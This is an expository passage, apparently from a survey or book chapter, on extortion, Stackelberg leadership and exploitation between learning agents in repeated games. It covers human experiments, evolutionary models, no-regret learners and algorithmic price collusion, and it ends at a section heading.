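When people play each other, the extortioner can change strategy and the victim has more reason to resist. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired students for 49 rounds of the dilemma. Without an extra incentive, nine players met the researchers' criteria for generosity, and there was no sign of extortion.

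In a second version, one player in each of 18 pairs could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. Ten of these 18 players succeeded, and many of them played much like extortioners. Their partners fought back by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative as the game went on. In another version, either player could win the bonus. Across the two bonus versions, extortioners earned less from the game itself than the partners of generous players earned when there was no bonus, so extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus.

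Unequal power had a stronger effect. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in each group played the dilemma separately with two partners. In some groups, this player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with a third person, who had been sitting out and earning nothing. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. The 13 extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 powerful players and their partners averaged 22.1 each. The extortioners took about 74% of the combined earnings above the 10 cents each player got for mutual defection. It was harder for the partners to refuse than for the students facing a program, because a partner who defected risked being replaced and earning nothing for ten rounds.

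An extortioner also does better if others can see how often it cooperates. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) uses a different game, in which the first player wants to cooperate if the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The second player can therefore profit by cooperating in, say, three quarters of the rounds. The players changed partners every round. When first players saw only their partner's last move, none of the 27 second players averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. When first players saw how often their partner had cooperated, second players could build a reputation for cooperating just often enough, and 10 of 29 averaged more than that payoff. In a version where players chose their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did.

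### Extortion in evolving populations

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new. In a single population, other players soon copy a successful extortioner. Extortioners then meet each other more often, and when they do, they earn only the payoff of mutual defection.

Population size determines how often this happens. Suppose a single player using win-stay, lose-shift joins a population of extortioners, and everyone plays everyone else. The newcomer makes a small gain, g, against each extortioner. Each extortioner gains χ × g against the newcomer and nothing against the others. With M players in total, the newcomer gains (M − 1) × g and each extortioner gains χ × g, so the newcomer does better if M is greater than 1 + χ. When χ = 3, for example, the newcomer does better in a population of five or more. Hilbe,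 Nowak and Sigmund report this threshold for the contest between the two strategies.

They also simulated populations that could adopt any strategy with a memory of one round. Extortion did well only in very small populations (up to about ten players with the payoffs they chose), where a player can succeed by earning more than its neighbours even if everyone earns little. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose.

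Extortion can still help cooperation get started. In a population that always defects, an extortioner earns the same as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift players can replace the extortioners. In the simulations, adding extortioners to a population of defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players made cooperation more common, although extortion was never the most common strategy.

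*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) similarly finds that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners could avoid harming each other by recognising their own kind, but this advantage would last only until their opponents evolved a way around the recognition. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that populations free to adopt any of the strategies studied spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous ones.

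The outcome changes when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at a similar speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adapting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts settled on extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

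Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. A fast-evolving host would soon switch from extortion to always defecting, which gives a higher payoff against cooperative symbionts, and the symbionts would then stop cooperating. A slow host keeps its strategy long enough for cooperation to remain the symbionts' best reply, so its slowness acts as a commitment that it doesn't have to announce or understand.

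## A fixed leader against a learner

A slowly evolving host can take most of the surplus because its partner adapts faster. The same can happen between two algorithms when one never changes its strategy and the other keeps learning. The learner only has to find out which action gives it the highest payoff against what the leader does, and it can do this without understanding the leader's plans.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader who knows both agents' payoffs can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to its one-round Stackelberg value. This holds against a learner using any no-regret algorithm, provided the game is long enough.

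### Playing the same strategy and waiting

The leader plays a slightly adjusted version of its Stackelberg strategy in every round. In the earlier game where Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right, Row could get nearly its Stackelberg value of 3.67 by playing top with probability 0.66. Column then gets 0.02 more from playing right than from playing left.

Each time Column plays left, it adds 0.02 to its expected regret. If it kept playing left in any fixed positive share of the rounds, its average regret could not shrink to zero, so a no-regret learner must play right in nearly all rounds. Row ends up with about 3.66 and Column with about 0.68, barely above its security level of 0.67.

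The general proof follows the same steps. The leader mixes in a little of some other strategy so that the response it wants becomes strictly best for the learner, and a no-regret learner then plays that response in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well whatever the leader does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that only the response the leader wants needs to be undominated.

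Column can take many rounds to learn to play left only rarely. Hartline gives a standard guarantee for multiplicative weights, the algorithm that favours actions with high past payoffs. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and n rounds, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For Column, this is about 3.3/√n. At a margin of 0.02 per mistake, the guarantee limits left to a tenth of rounds only after nearly 2.8 million rounds. If Row plays top with probability 0.6, the margin rises to 0.2 and about 28,000 rounds are enough, but Row's long-run payoff falls to 3.6. These are worst-case figures, and a learner facing an unchanging opponent may adapt much sooner.

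In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) work out how the leader should balance the two losses. If the learner's total regret over T rounds grows like √T, the leader can keep its total shortfall from the Stackelberg value to about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero, though slowly. They show that this rate is essentially the best any leader can achieve against learners in general.

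In chicken, the leader needs no adjustment. It dares in every round, and the learner earns 0.5 more by yielding than by daring, so the payoffs approach 3.5 for the leader and 1.5 for the learner.

### When the leader can get more

A leader that varies its play over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value, depending on the game and the learner's algorithm.

Many common no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are *mean-based*, which means they almost always play an action whose total payoff against all the leader's past moves is the highest or close to it. They weight old moves as much as recent ones, so the leader can build up a history of moves that later misleads the learner.

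Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner has three actions. In the version below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play bottom while the learner plays right, but the learner's best response to bottom is middle. To make right a best response, the leader has to play top at least half the time, which cancels out its gains, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

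Now suppose the leader plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total over those 1,000 rounds.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

The leader earns nothing for the first 550 rounds and 2 per round for the remaining 450, an average of 0.9. A real mean-based learner would switch less sharply, which lowers this average a little. The learner's payoffs add up to 0. No single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret, even though it would have earned 450 points by playing middle instead of right in the last 450 rounds.

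*Swap regret* measures this kind of loss as the most the learner could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action and using it every time it played that action. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm makes its average swap regret shrink to zero as well. Hartline explains that the algorithm in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to right, the record for right starts empty, so it shows at once that middle would be better, and the leader's plan fails.

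A leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. We can show this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played right, for example, right must be close to a best response to the leader's average behaviour in those rounds, because otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping right for another action. The leader could have committed to that average behaviour in a single round and received the same response. Its average payoff in this group is therefore at most about its Stackelberg value, and the same holds for every other group.

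"In the long run" matters because even a little swap regret can raise the leader's payoff a lot. In one of Hartline's examples, the wrong response lowers the learner's payoff by, say, 0.01 but raises the leader's by 1. A learner with an average regret of just 0.005 could then be giving the leader 0.5 per round, by responding wrongly in half the rounds, in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

With two actions, every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner. The learner can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two replacements. No leader can therefore average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner in chicken or the prisoner's dilemma.

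### Why the same learner defects in the dilemma

In the one-round dilemma, the Stackelberg value is only 1, the payoff of mutual defection. So the theorem guarantees the leader only what it could get by defecting, and the limit for two actions means it cannot get more. Against this kind of learner, the leader cannot get close to the 4.33 that it can approach in the repeated game.

A no-regret learner evaluates its actions as if the leader's moves were fixed, so the threat and the promise in the leader's schedule cannot affect it. The learner defects and the leader's best reply is to defect too, which leaves no surplus to divide.

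Lopsided cooperation can still arise in a game like chicken, where the follower's best response in a single round gives the leader most of the surplus. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, it arises only if the learner can connect its own moves with what the leader does next.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone tested both situations in their 2001 experiment, 18 years before the theorem. They paired Q-learners with each other and with two fixed leaders.

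*Bully* always plays the action that earns it the most once the other agent best-responds. It dares in chicken and defects in the dilemma. *Godfather* looks for a pair of actions that gives both agents more than their security levels, and starts by playing its own half. It continues as long as the learner plays the other half. After any other move, it holds the learner to its security level in the next round. In the dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat. In chicken, it yields, and punishes by daring.

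As before, the learners either had no memory or remembered their own last move, and each pairing played 100 runs of 30,000 rounds. The learners had a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and they chose at random in a tenth of the rounds. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy named on the left over the last 5,000 rounds, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

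| | Chicken, against no memory | Chicken, against memory | Dilemma, against no memory | Dilemma, against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner without memory** | 2.45 (0.70) | 2.39 (0.44) | 1.18 (0.12) | 1.17 (0.04) |
| **Learner with memory** | 2.54 (0.53) | 2.87 (0.02) | 1.16 (0.03) | 1.20 (0.09) |
| **Bully** | 3.38 (0.01) | 3.37 (0.00) | 1.20 (0.01) | 1.20 (0.01) |
| **Godfather** | 2.85 (0.01) | 2.95 (0.00) | 1.38 (0.32) | 2.95 (0.00) |

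When two learners played chicken, most pairings averaged about 2.5, and chance decided which learner would dare. Bully, by contrast, earned about 3.37 against either learner in practically every run.

One would expect that figure from a learner that always yields except when it moves at random. With two actions, a learner that moves at random in a tenth of the rounds picks the wrong action in a twentieth of all rounds. Bully then averages 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. By the same calculation, the learner averages 1.475, slightly less than the 1.5 it could have guaranteed itself by never experimenting.

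In the dilemma, Bully earned only 1.2, and the 0.2 above mutual defection again came from the learner's random moves. Godfather earned 2.95, but only against the learner with memory. Godfather copies the learner's last move, so a learner that remembers this move can learn that Godfather will cooperate next round only if it cooperates now. The learner without memory has the same discount factor, but every move leads it back to the same situation, so future payoffs cannot affect its choice. Godfather still got it to cooperate occasionally, which explains the higher average and the large variation.

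Godfather split the surplus equally in the dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the only pair of fixed actions there that gives both agents more than 1. But memory also makes a learner vulnerable to less generous leaders. Press and Dyson's simulated learners, for example, gave in to an extortioner. Littman and Stone suspected that even the learner without memory might be exploitable. A leader could teach it to cooperate, defect against it for a few rounds, and then go back to teaching, though they noted that the leader would need detailed knowledge of the learner's update rule and settings.

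Leading does not always come at the follower's expense. Littman and Stone also tried a game called assurance, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and an agent that defects alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. Two learners often settled on mutual defection there and averaged between 1.4 and 1.9. Bully always cooperated and earned 2.85, and its partner, by the same arithmetic as before, earned 2.95. (In a fourth game, where cooperating was best whatever the other agent did, every pairing cooperated.)

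Leading is not always wise, since two Bullies playing chicken would both dare forever. Littman and Stone also thought a player might benefit from convincing a leader that the player cannot recognise the effects of its own actions, since threats would then be pointless.

### Leading without knowing the follower's payoffs

A leader playing Bully has to know how the learner will respond, which depends on the learner's payoffs. A leader that doesn't know this at the start would have to find out by watching the learner adapt.

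Zhang and colleagues prove that this cannot work against every no-regret learner. They construct two games in which the leader's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the leader uses to find out which game it is in, some no-regret learner will keep the leader's payoff a constant amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can sometimes make moves that lower its own payoff, as long as they become rare, and it can use them to hide its preferences. A leader that knew the learner's payoffs from the start could secure its Stackelberg value in either game.

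The leader can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates. Suppose that Column, in the first example game, shifts its probabilities after each round towards whatever would have been better against Row's last mixture. Row can then search for the point at which Column's preference changes:

| Row plays top with probability | Column shifts towards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | right |
| 0.75 | left |
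| 0.625 | right |
| 0.6875 | left |
| 0.656 | right |

After five tests, Row knows that the boundary lies between 0.656 and 0.6875. It can commit to 0.656 and earn 3.656 per round once Column has adapted, without having learned Column's payoffs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a search like this works when both agents have two actions. For larger games, they analyse learners that use mirror ascent, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. If the leader knows the exact update rule, it can use each change in the learner's probabilities to calculate the payoff differences that caused it. Both methods assume that the leader observes these probabilities, not just the learner's moves, which is a strong assumption about rivals in a real market.

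A leader can only slowly test how a mean-based learner will respond, because the learner responds to the leader's average behaviour since the start. If Row has played top for 1,000 rounds, it must play bottom for 500 before top's share falls to two thirds and Column starts to consider right. After 10,000 rounds of top, the same test takes 5,000 rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) cites a proof by Brown and colleagues that the number of rounds needed to get close to the Stackelberg value can grow exponentially with the number of actions the learner has.

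Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore give the leader the easier goal of finding a strategy that no *small* change would noticeably improve. The number of rounds their algorithm needs grows much more slowly with the number of actions, but it still grows exponentially with the precision required. They also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable.

The easier goal may leave the leader with little. If Row always plays top, Column plays left and Row earns 2. If Row plays top 95% of the time, Column still plays left and Row's payoff falls to 1.95. So a leader that tries only small changes would stop at 2, the same as in simultaneous play, and never discover that a larger change would earn it 3.67.

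The learner may also be uncertain about its own payoffs. Donahue and colleagues (2024) showed that when both agents are learning, there are games in which at least one of them falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by an amount that does not shrink as the game goes on. This can happen when payoffs are nearly tied. A Column still estimating its payoffs from noisy experience could easily make the 0.02 mistake that lowers Row's payoff by 2 points.

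These negative results are about the worst case. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) study typical games and assume a stronger follower that knows its own payoffs and plans its moves to influence what the leader learns. In repeated pricing, the seller, who leads, gains nothing by learning about such a buyer. A patient buyer can refuse early offers to appear less keen, and no pricing policy earns the seller more than offering the best single-round price every time.

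Pricing is unusual in this respect. Albert and colleagues prove that in randomly drawn games, the probability that the leader can benefit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types increases. They assume that the leader knows how likely each type is and can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. They also show only that learning can beat the best fixed strategy, not that the leader does as well as it would if it knew the follower's payoffs.

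### High prices without threats

A fixed strategy can also benefit the agent that adapts to it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same item. The buyer always buys from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1, and the sellers share the sale if their prices are equal. Each seller chooses from k evenly spaced prices. In a single round, competition drives the price down to at most 2/k, or 0.02 if there are 100 possible prices.

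The first seller installs a no-regret algorithm. The second then picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution that never responds to anything the first seller does. (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call the first seller the leader because it enters the market first. But the second is the one that stays fixed while the other adapts, so it has the leader's role.)

Suppose the leader makes every price equally likely. If there are many possible prices, the learner sells at price p with probability of about 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at a price of 0.5, where the learner averages 0.25. The leader makes the sale when its own price is below 0.5, which happens half the time and at an average price of 0.25, so it averages 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, and the learner earns twice as much as the leader.

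The second seller can do better with a distribution that draws the learner's price up towards 1. For every price p between some level v and 1, it charges more than p with probability v/p. The learner then earns v on average at any of these prices, because p × v/p = v, and a tiny adjustment is enough to make it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts it most of the time and earns v × ln(1/v) on average. This is highest when v is 1/e, and both sellers then earn 1/e, or about 0.37. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same values numerically for up to 200 possible prices.

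Economists have usually argued that prices this high require either a threat to punish undercutting or a seller that fails to maximise its profit. Here the second seller's price distribution never changes, so it cannot contain a threat. And if the first seller's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to another algorithm. The second seller doesn't have to find the best distribution. As long as it earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices, both sellers earn a share of the monopoly revenue that does not vanish as the price steps become finer. The same holds in a version where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, if buyers are sensitive enough to price.

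Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices do fall to competitive levels when both sellers are mean-based no-regret learners, and earlier work had shown the same for two no-swap-regret learners. But their bound on how long this takes for mean-based learners grows like k^(3k), so the proof does not guarantee that prices would fall within any realistic time.

The second seller's best distribution gives it the Stackelberg value of the pricing game, but the two sellers still earn about the same amount, about 0.37 each. Against a hostile rival, each could guarantee itself only a payoff near zero. Both sellers' gains come from the buyer, who pays an average price of about 0.74.

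## Which of two learners ends up leading

So far, one agent has been the leader by assumption, because its strategy was fixed. When both agents learn, neither is assigned that role. In Littman and Stone's chicken experiment, two memoryless learners used the same rule and settings, and which one ended up daring depended on chance. Agents built by different firms will usually differ, for example in how fast they learn.

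### Speed and the order of play

When one agent learns much more slowly than the other, the fast agent has time to reach its best response before the slow one has changed much, so the slow agent is in effect the leader. Researchers call this difference in learning speed a *separation of timescales*.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) applies the idea to people who adapt to a model that scores them. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, who change whatever the score rewards. If the bank retrains its model once a year, the applicants adapt long before the next version, so the bank leads. If it retrains every night, the bank adapts to the applicants' slowly changing behaviour, so the applicants lead. The paper shows that natural learning procedures can converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium (the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response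 to it) with either side as the leader, depending on how often each one updates.

In some cases, both sides had a lower expected loss when the people led, so leading does not have to hurt the other side. These results come from linear and logistic regression with simple payoffs for the people being judged. The analysis also assumes that people adapt at a fixed speed, although in practice they can sometimes choose it.

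### Who dares in chicken

The effect of speed can be worked out exactly for two policy-gradient learners in chicken. Let u be agent 1's probability of daring minus one half, and let v be the same for agent 2. Agent 1 then earns 2.25 − 2.5v from daring and 2.25 − 1.5v from yielding, so daring pays more by −v. Each agent changes its probability in proportion to this difference:

u′ = −a · v

v′ = −b · u

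Here u′ and v′ are the rates of change, and a and b are the learning rates of agents 1 and 2.

If both agents lean towards daring (u and v are both positive), both begin to back down. The first to become more likely to yield than to dare loses, because the other then has a reason to become bolder again. This favours the slower learner. If both lean towards yielding, both become bolder, and the first to become more likely to dare than to yield wins. This favours the faster learner.

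The line v = √(b/a)·u is the exact boundary between starting points that lead to different leaders. If the agents start below it, agent 1 ends up daring and earns 3.5 while agent 2 yields and earns 1.5, and if they start above it, the roles and payoffs are swapped. This is because the two equations make √b·u − √a·v grow exponentially without changing sign, while √b·u + √a·v shrinks towards zero.

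If agent 1 learns a quarter as fast as agent 2, the line is v = 2u. The table shows how often agent 1 wins, assuming all starting points within each group are equally likely.

| Agent 1 learns | Wins when both lean towards daring | Wins when both lean towards yielding |
|---|---|---|
| at the same speed | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times more slowly | 75% | 25% |
| 25 times more slowly | 90% | 10% |
| 100 times more slowly | 95% | 5% |

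In the remaining starts, only one agent leans towards daring, and that agent always wins. Agent 1 wins from exactly half of all starting points at any speed, though the speed affects which ones.

An extremely slow agent 1 therefore leads by committing to whichever action it happened to lean towards at the start. If it leans even slightly towards yielding, agent 2 learns to dare before agent 1 has changed much, and agent 1 then learns to yield. A Stackelberg leader in the same position would choose to dare.

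### The Red King and the Red Queen

Biologists have asked the same question about mutualisms, in which two species exchange services that benefit both. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, contrast the Red King effect, in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the larger share of the benefits, with the opposite hypothesis, the Red Queen effect. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* credits the Red King effect to Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003).

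The chicken calculation can produce either effect. Let u and v now be the shares of darers in two populations, each minus one half, and suppose the shares follow the same equations. The slower population has the advantage when darers are common in both, and the faster one does when darers are rare in both.

Changing the payoffs can change which population wins more often. With the usual payoffs, daring is worthwhile only if the other side dares less than half the time. Raising the payoff for yielding to a darer from 1.5 to 2 lowers this break-even point to one third, so both populations are above it at more of the starting points. A population that changes four times more slowly than the other then wins from 58% of starting points. If the payoff is 1.25 instead, the break-even point rises to two thirds and the slower population wins from only 42%.

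Gao and colleagues find shifts in both directions when they let partners in their model reward each other. Unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also turn one effect into the other. The result can change over time too. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulation of hosts and symbionts, the fast side gained only at first.

*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* cites later work that predicts fast evolution is always an advantage when one species harms the other. In the paper's own numerical examples, however, either predator or prey can get ahead.

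Evidence from nature does not settle the matter. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* accepts that theoretical models show Red King effects, but cautions that they are simplified and focus on the resources two partners exchange. It reports that fast molecular evolution seems typical of organisms that cannot live without a partner or host. This finding does not rule out an advantage for slowness, because small populations and relaxed selection can also speed up evolution, and a high rate does not show which partner gets the larger share.

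### When the follower gains more

In chicken, speed matters because it can affect which of two uneven equilibria the learners reach. If there is only one equilibrium, learning slowly may not by itself give a learner any advantage. Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells 28 − p + (2/3)r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each firm follows the gradient of its own profit, both prices converge to 21 and each firm earns 441. The learning rates affect only how long this takes. A much slower firm faces a rival that always best-responds, but it never exploits this because it treats the rival's current price as fixed.

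Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the slow learner a gradient that also includes the follower's reaction. In the price example, the follower raises its price by one third of any increase in the leader's price. At a price of 21, a small increase has no direct effect on the leader's profit, but each one-point rise in the follower's price adds 14 to it. The full gradient is therefore 14 × 1/3, or about 4.7, and the leader keeps raising its price until it reaches 24, where the follower's best response is 22.

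| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow firm ignores the reaction** | 21 | 21 | 441 | 441 |
| **Slow firm anticipates the reaction** | 24 | 22 | 448 | 484 |

For learners with noisy gradients, Fiez and colleagues let the leader's learning rate shrink until it is negligible next to the follower's. In zero-sum games, they prove that the learners converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium with probability one. In other games, they prove convergence to a stable resting point of the learning process. They also bound how long the learners need to get near a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if they start close enough to it. These equilibria are local, meaning that no small change would help the leader. The guarantees don't cover a leader that uses ordinary gradient learning at a slower rate than the follower, which the paper treats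 as a separate process.

Calculating the follower's reaction requires knowing the follower's payoffs. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2024) describes a leader that doesn't need them. It tries a slightly different strategy, holds it until the follower has adapted, and only then uses its own payoff to decide which way to move. In the price example, when a firm raises its price from 21 to 22, its profit first drops to 440, then rises to about 445 once the rival has adjusted. The firm would reverse the increase if it judged the result immediately, but after waiting it would raise the price further.

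Loftin and colleagues prove that this method reaches a local Stackelberg equilibrium under the same conditions as the earlier one, as long as the follower approaches its best response fast enough. That condition excludes the no-regret learners that hide their preferences by occasionally making moves that lower their own reward. The paper also gives a procedure for two identical learners to negotiate who leads while they are still learning, which would remove the need to assign roles in advance.

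In the price example, leading raises a firm's profit, but following raises it more. The slow firm leads, and its foresight adds 7 to its own profit and 43 to the fast firm's, because the fast firm can undercut the leader's high price and sell more. Each firm could guarantee itself 196 even if its rival gave the product away. The leader earns 252 more than that, and the follower earns 288 more. Both firms would therefore rather follow than lead, whereas in the game of chicken both would rather lead.

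Meylahn and Schäfer cite Brown and MacKay (2023) among the warnings that pricing algorithms can endanger competition. In this example, prices rise without an agreement or a threat. One firm only has to be slow enough for its rival to adapt and farsighted enough to expect that adaptation. As in the earlier model of two sellers, the gains come at the buyers' expense.

### Ordinary learners in repeated dilemmas

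In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners' memory limits how unevenly they can split the surplus. A learner that remembers one round has four situations to respond to and two possible moves in each, which makes 16 rules. Meylahn and Schäfer report that only three pairs of these rules can be equilibria, in which both learners always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift. Because both learners use the same rule in each pair, they earn the same on average over a long game. They may still pass through uneven phases, particularly if they never stop experimenting.

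Suppose that Row and Column alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only Row defects, so that Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. If Column remembers only the last round, it has to cooperate after Row's permitted defection for mutual cooperation to resume. But then Row can defect every round and earn 5 each time, because Column cannot tell a second defection in a row from the first. If Column remembers two rounds, it can detect and punish the extra defection, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if both agents have a discount factor of at least about 0.84.

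*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the folk theorem for learning agents. If the learners are patient and remember enough rounds, Q-learning can settle near almost any division that gives each agent more than a minimum, which in the dilemma is the security level of 1. Gradient learners can reach the same range of outcomes. However, the Q-learning theorem assumes that the learning steps are small and that the learners' estimates start close to those that support the division. It therefore shows that ordinary learners can keep a lopsided split, but not how often they would reach one.

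*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates when cooperation is stable for learners that remember only the previous round. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Mutual win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c). If b is three times c, the learners must value the next round more than half as much as the current one. Grim trigger has a lower threshold, c/b, which is one third in this example, but it becomes unstable when learners are very patient and rarely experiment. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, because a patient learner facing it would switch to cooperating unconditionally.

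The same study finds that some apparent cooperation depends on poor exploration. In a single-round dilemma, where defecting always brings a higher reward, learners that start with optimistic estimates can remain mostly cooperative if they rarely try defecting. This cooperation disappears once the exploration rate passes a threshold. A test run that shows two agents cooperating therefore doesn't prove that either has an incentive to keep cooperating.

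Unequal learning rates can produce cooperation in a large population without giving slow learners a larger share. Wolfe and Plotkin's population with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat, where each learner earns nearly the payoff of mutual cooperation. At exactly this strategy, the gap between a learner's two probabilities of cooperating equals c/b. Its partner then earns the same payoff whatever the partner does, so a gradient learner in the partner's position cannot raise its payoff by changing its strategy.

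The difference in learning rates matters mainly at the beginning. When Wolfe and Plotkin started with varied rates and later gave everyone the same low rate, cooperation still emerged. When they started with equal rates and varied them only later, the population defected.

Variation in learning rates also helps a cooperative population recover. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 simulations for each case, disturbing the strategies of randomly chosen learners. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with equal rates never did. The effect is less reliable in small groups, and groups of ten often failed to cooperate. Random noise can have the same effect as varied rates in a large population, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The population result therefore gives little reason to expect two agents to cooperate just because one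 learns more slowly.

### Learners that are hard to satisfy

A learner can also gain an advantage by abandoning an arrangement more quickly. In Wang and Wu's model (*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, 2026), each learner keeps a belief about the other's strategy and plays close to its best response. From time to time, it tests the belief against what it has observed and replaces it if the test fails. It also occasionally replaces a belief that has passed, which can upset the current arrangement, but it does so less often when it expects a high payoff.

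Each learner's exploration rule converts its expected payoff into a score, and the chance of exploring falls as the score rises. The learner with the lowest score is therefore the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium, so the equilibria that last are those in which the lowest score is as high as possible. Wang and Wu prove that, as exploration and testing errors become rare, the learners spend nearly all their time near these equilibria.

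Suppose two such learners could sustain any division of the surplus in the dilemma. If both use their payoff as the score, the lower of their two scores is highest when each gets 3. If Column's rule instead counts its payoff at half its value, Column explores more often than Row at the same payoff. The lower score is then highest when Row gets 1.88 and Column gets 3.75, so Column takes about three quarters of the surplus. Column gets the larger share because outcomes it finds merely acceptable do not last. The slow learner's advantage in chicken was nearly the opposite, because it came from keeping its position while the other learner moved.

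One learner can exploit a shared algorithm in a similar way. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) study an algorithm that leads all players to the outcome with the highest total payoff, even though each sees only its own moves and payoffs. A content player repeats its last move and very rarely tries another. If its payoff changes, it accepts the new outcome with a probability that rises with the new payoff. If it doesn't accept, it becomes discontent and moves at random until it accepts an outcome.

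The algorithm is tested on a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players use the algorithm with the same settings, they cooperate. A player accepts a payoff x with probability ε^(b(1 − x)), where ε is a small number and a higher b makes the player choosier. In one example, both players start with b at 1/2, and then player 1 raises its b to 1. If ε is 0.01, player 1's chance of accepting mutual cooperation falls from 32% to 10%, while its chance of accepting the 0.8 from defecting alone falls only from 63% to 40%. In the long run, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates.

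Player 2 now gets 0, although it could guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. This is exploitation rather than lopsided cooperation, because player 2 would be better off if neither player cooperated. Player 2 stays because the algorithm allows a player, in rare cases, to accept even a payoff of 0. Once it has accepted a payoff, the player has no reason to move as long as that payoff doesn't change.

If player 2 is already as choosy as the algorithm permits, player 1 can't win by changing how choosy it is, or by defecting in every round. Shah and Marden construct a different algorithm with which player 1 still gets its 0.8. They also prove that whenever players who see only their own moves and payoffs share an algorithm that always leads to the highest total payoff, there is a game in which one of them gains by switching to another algorithm.

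In the proof, the deviating player keeps running the shared algorithm but feeds it false payoffs, entering 0.9 when it receives 0.8 and only 0.02 when it receives 0.5. The algorithm then calculates a total payoff of 0.9 for lone defection and 0.52 for mutual cooperation, so it leads both players to the outcome the deviator wants. The other player cannot detect the deception because it observes only its own payoffs. Shah and Marden suggest that learners may need to communicate or coordinate to protect themselves against such a player.

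## Agents trained to shape what others learn

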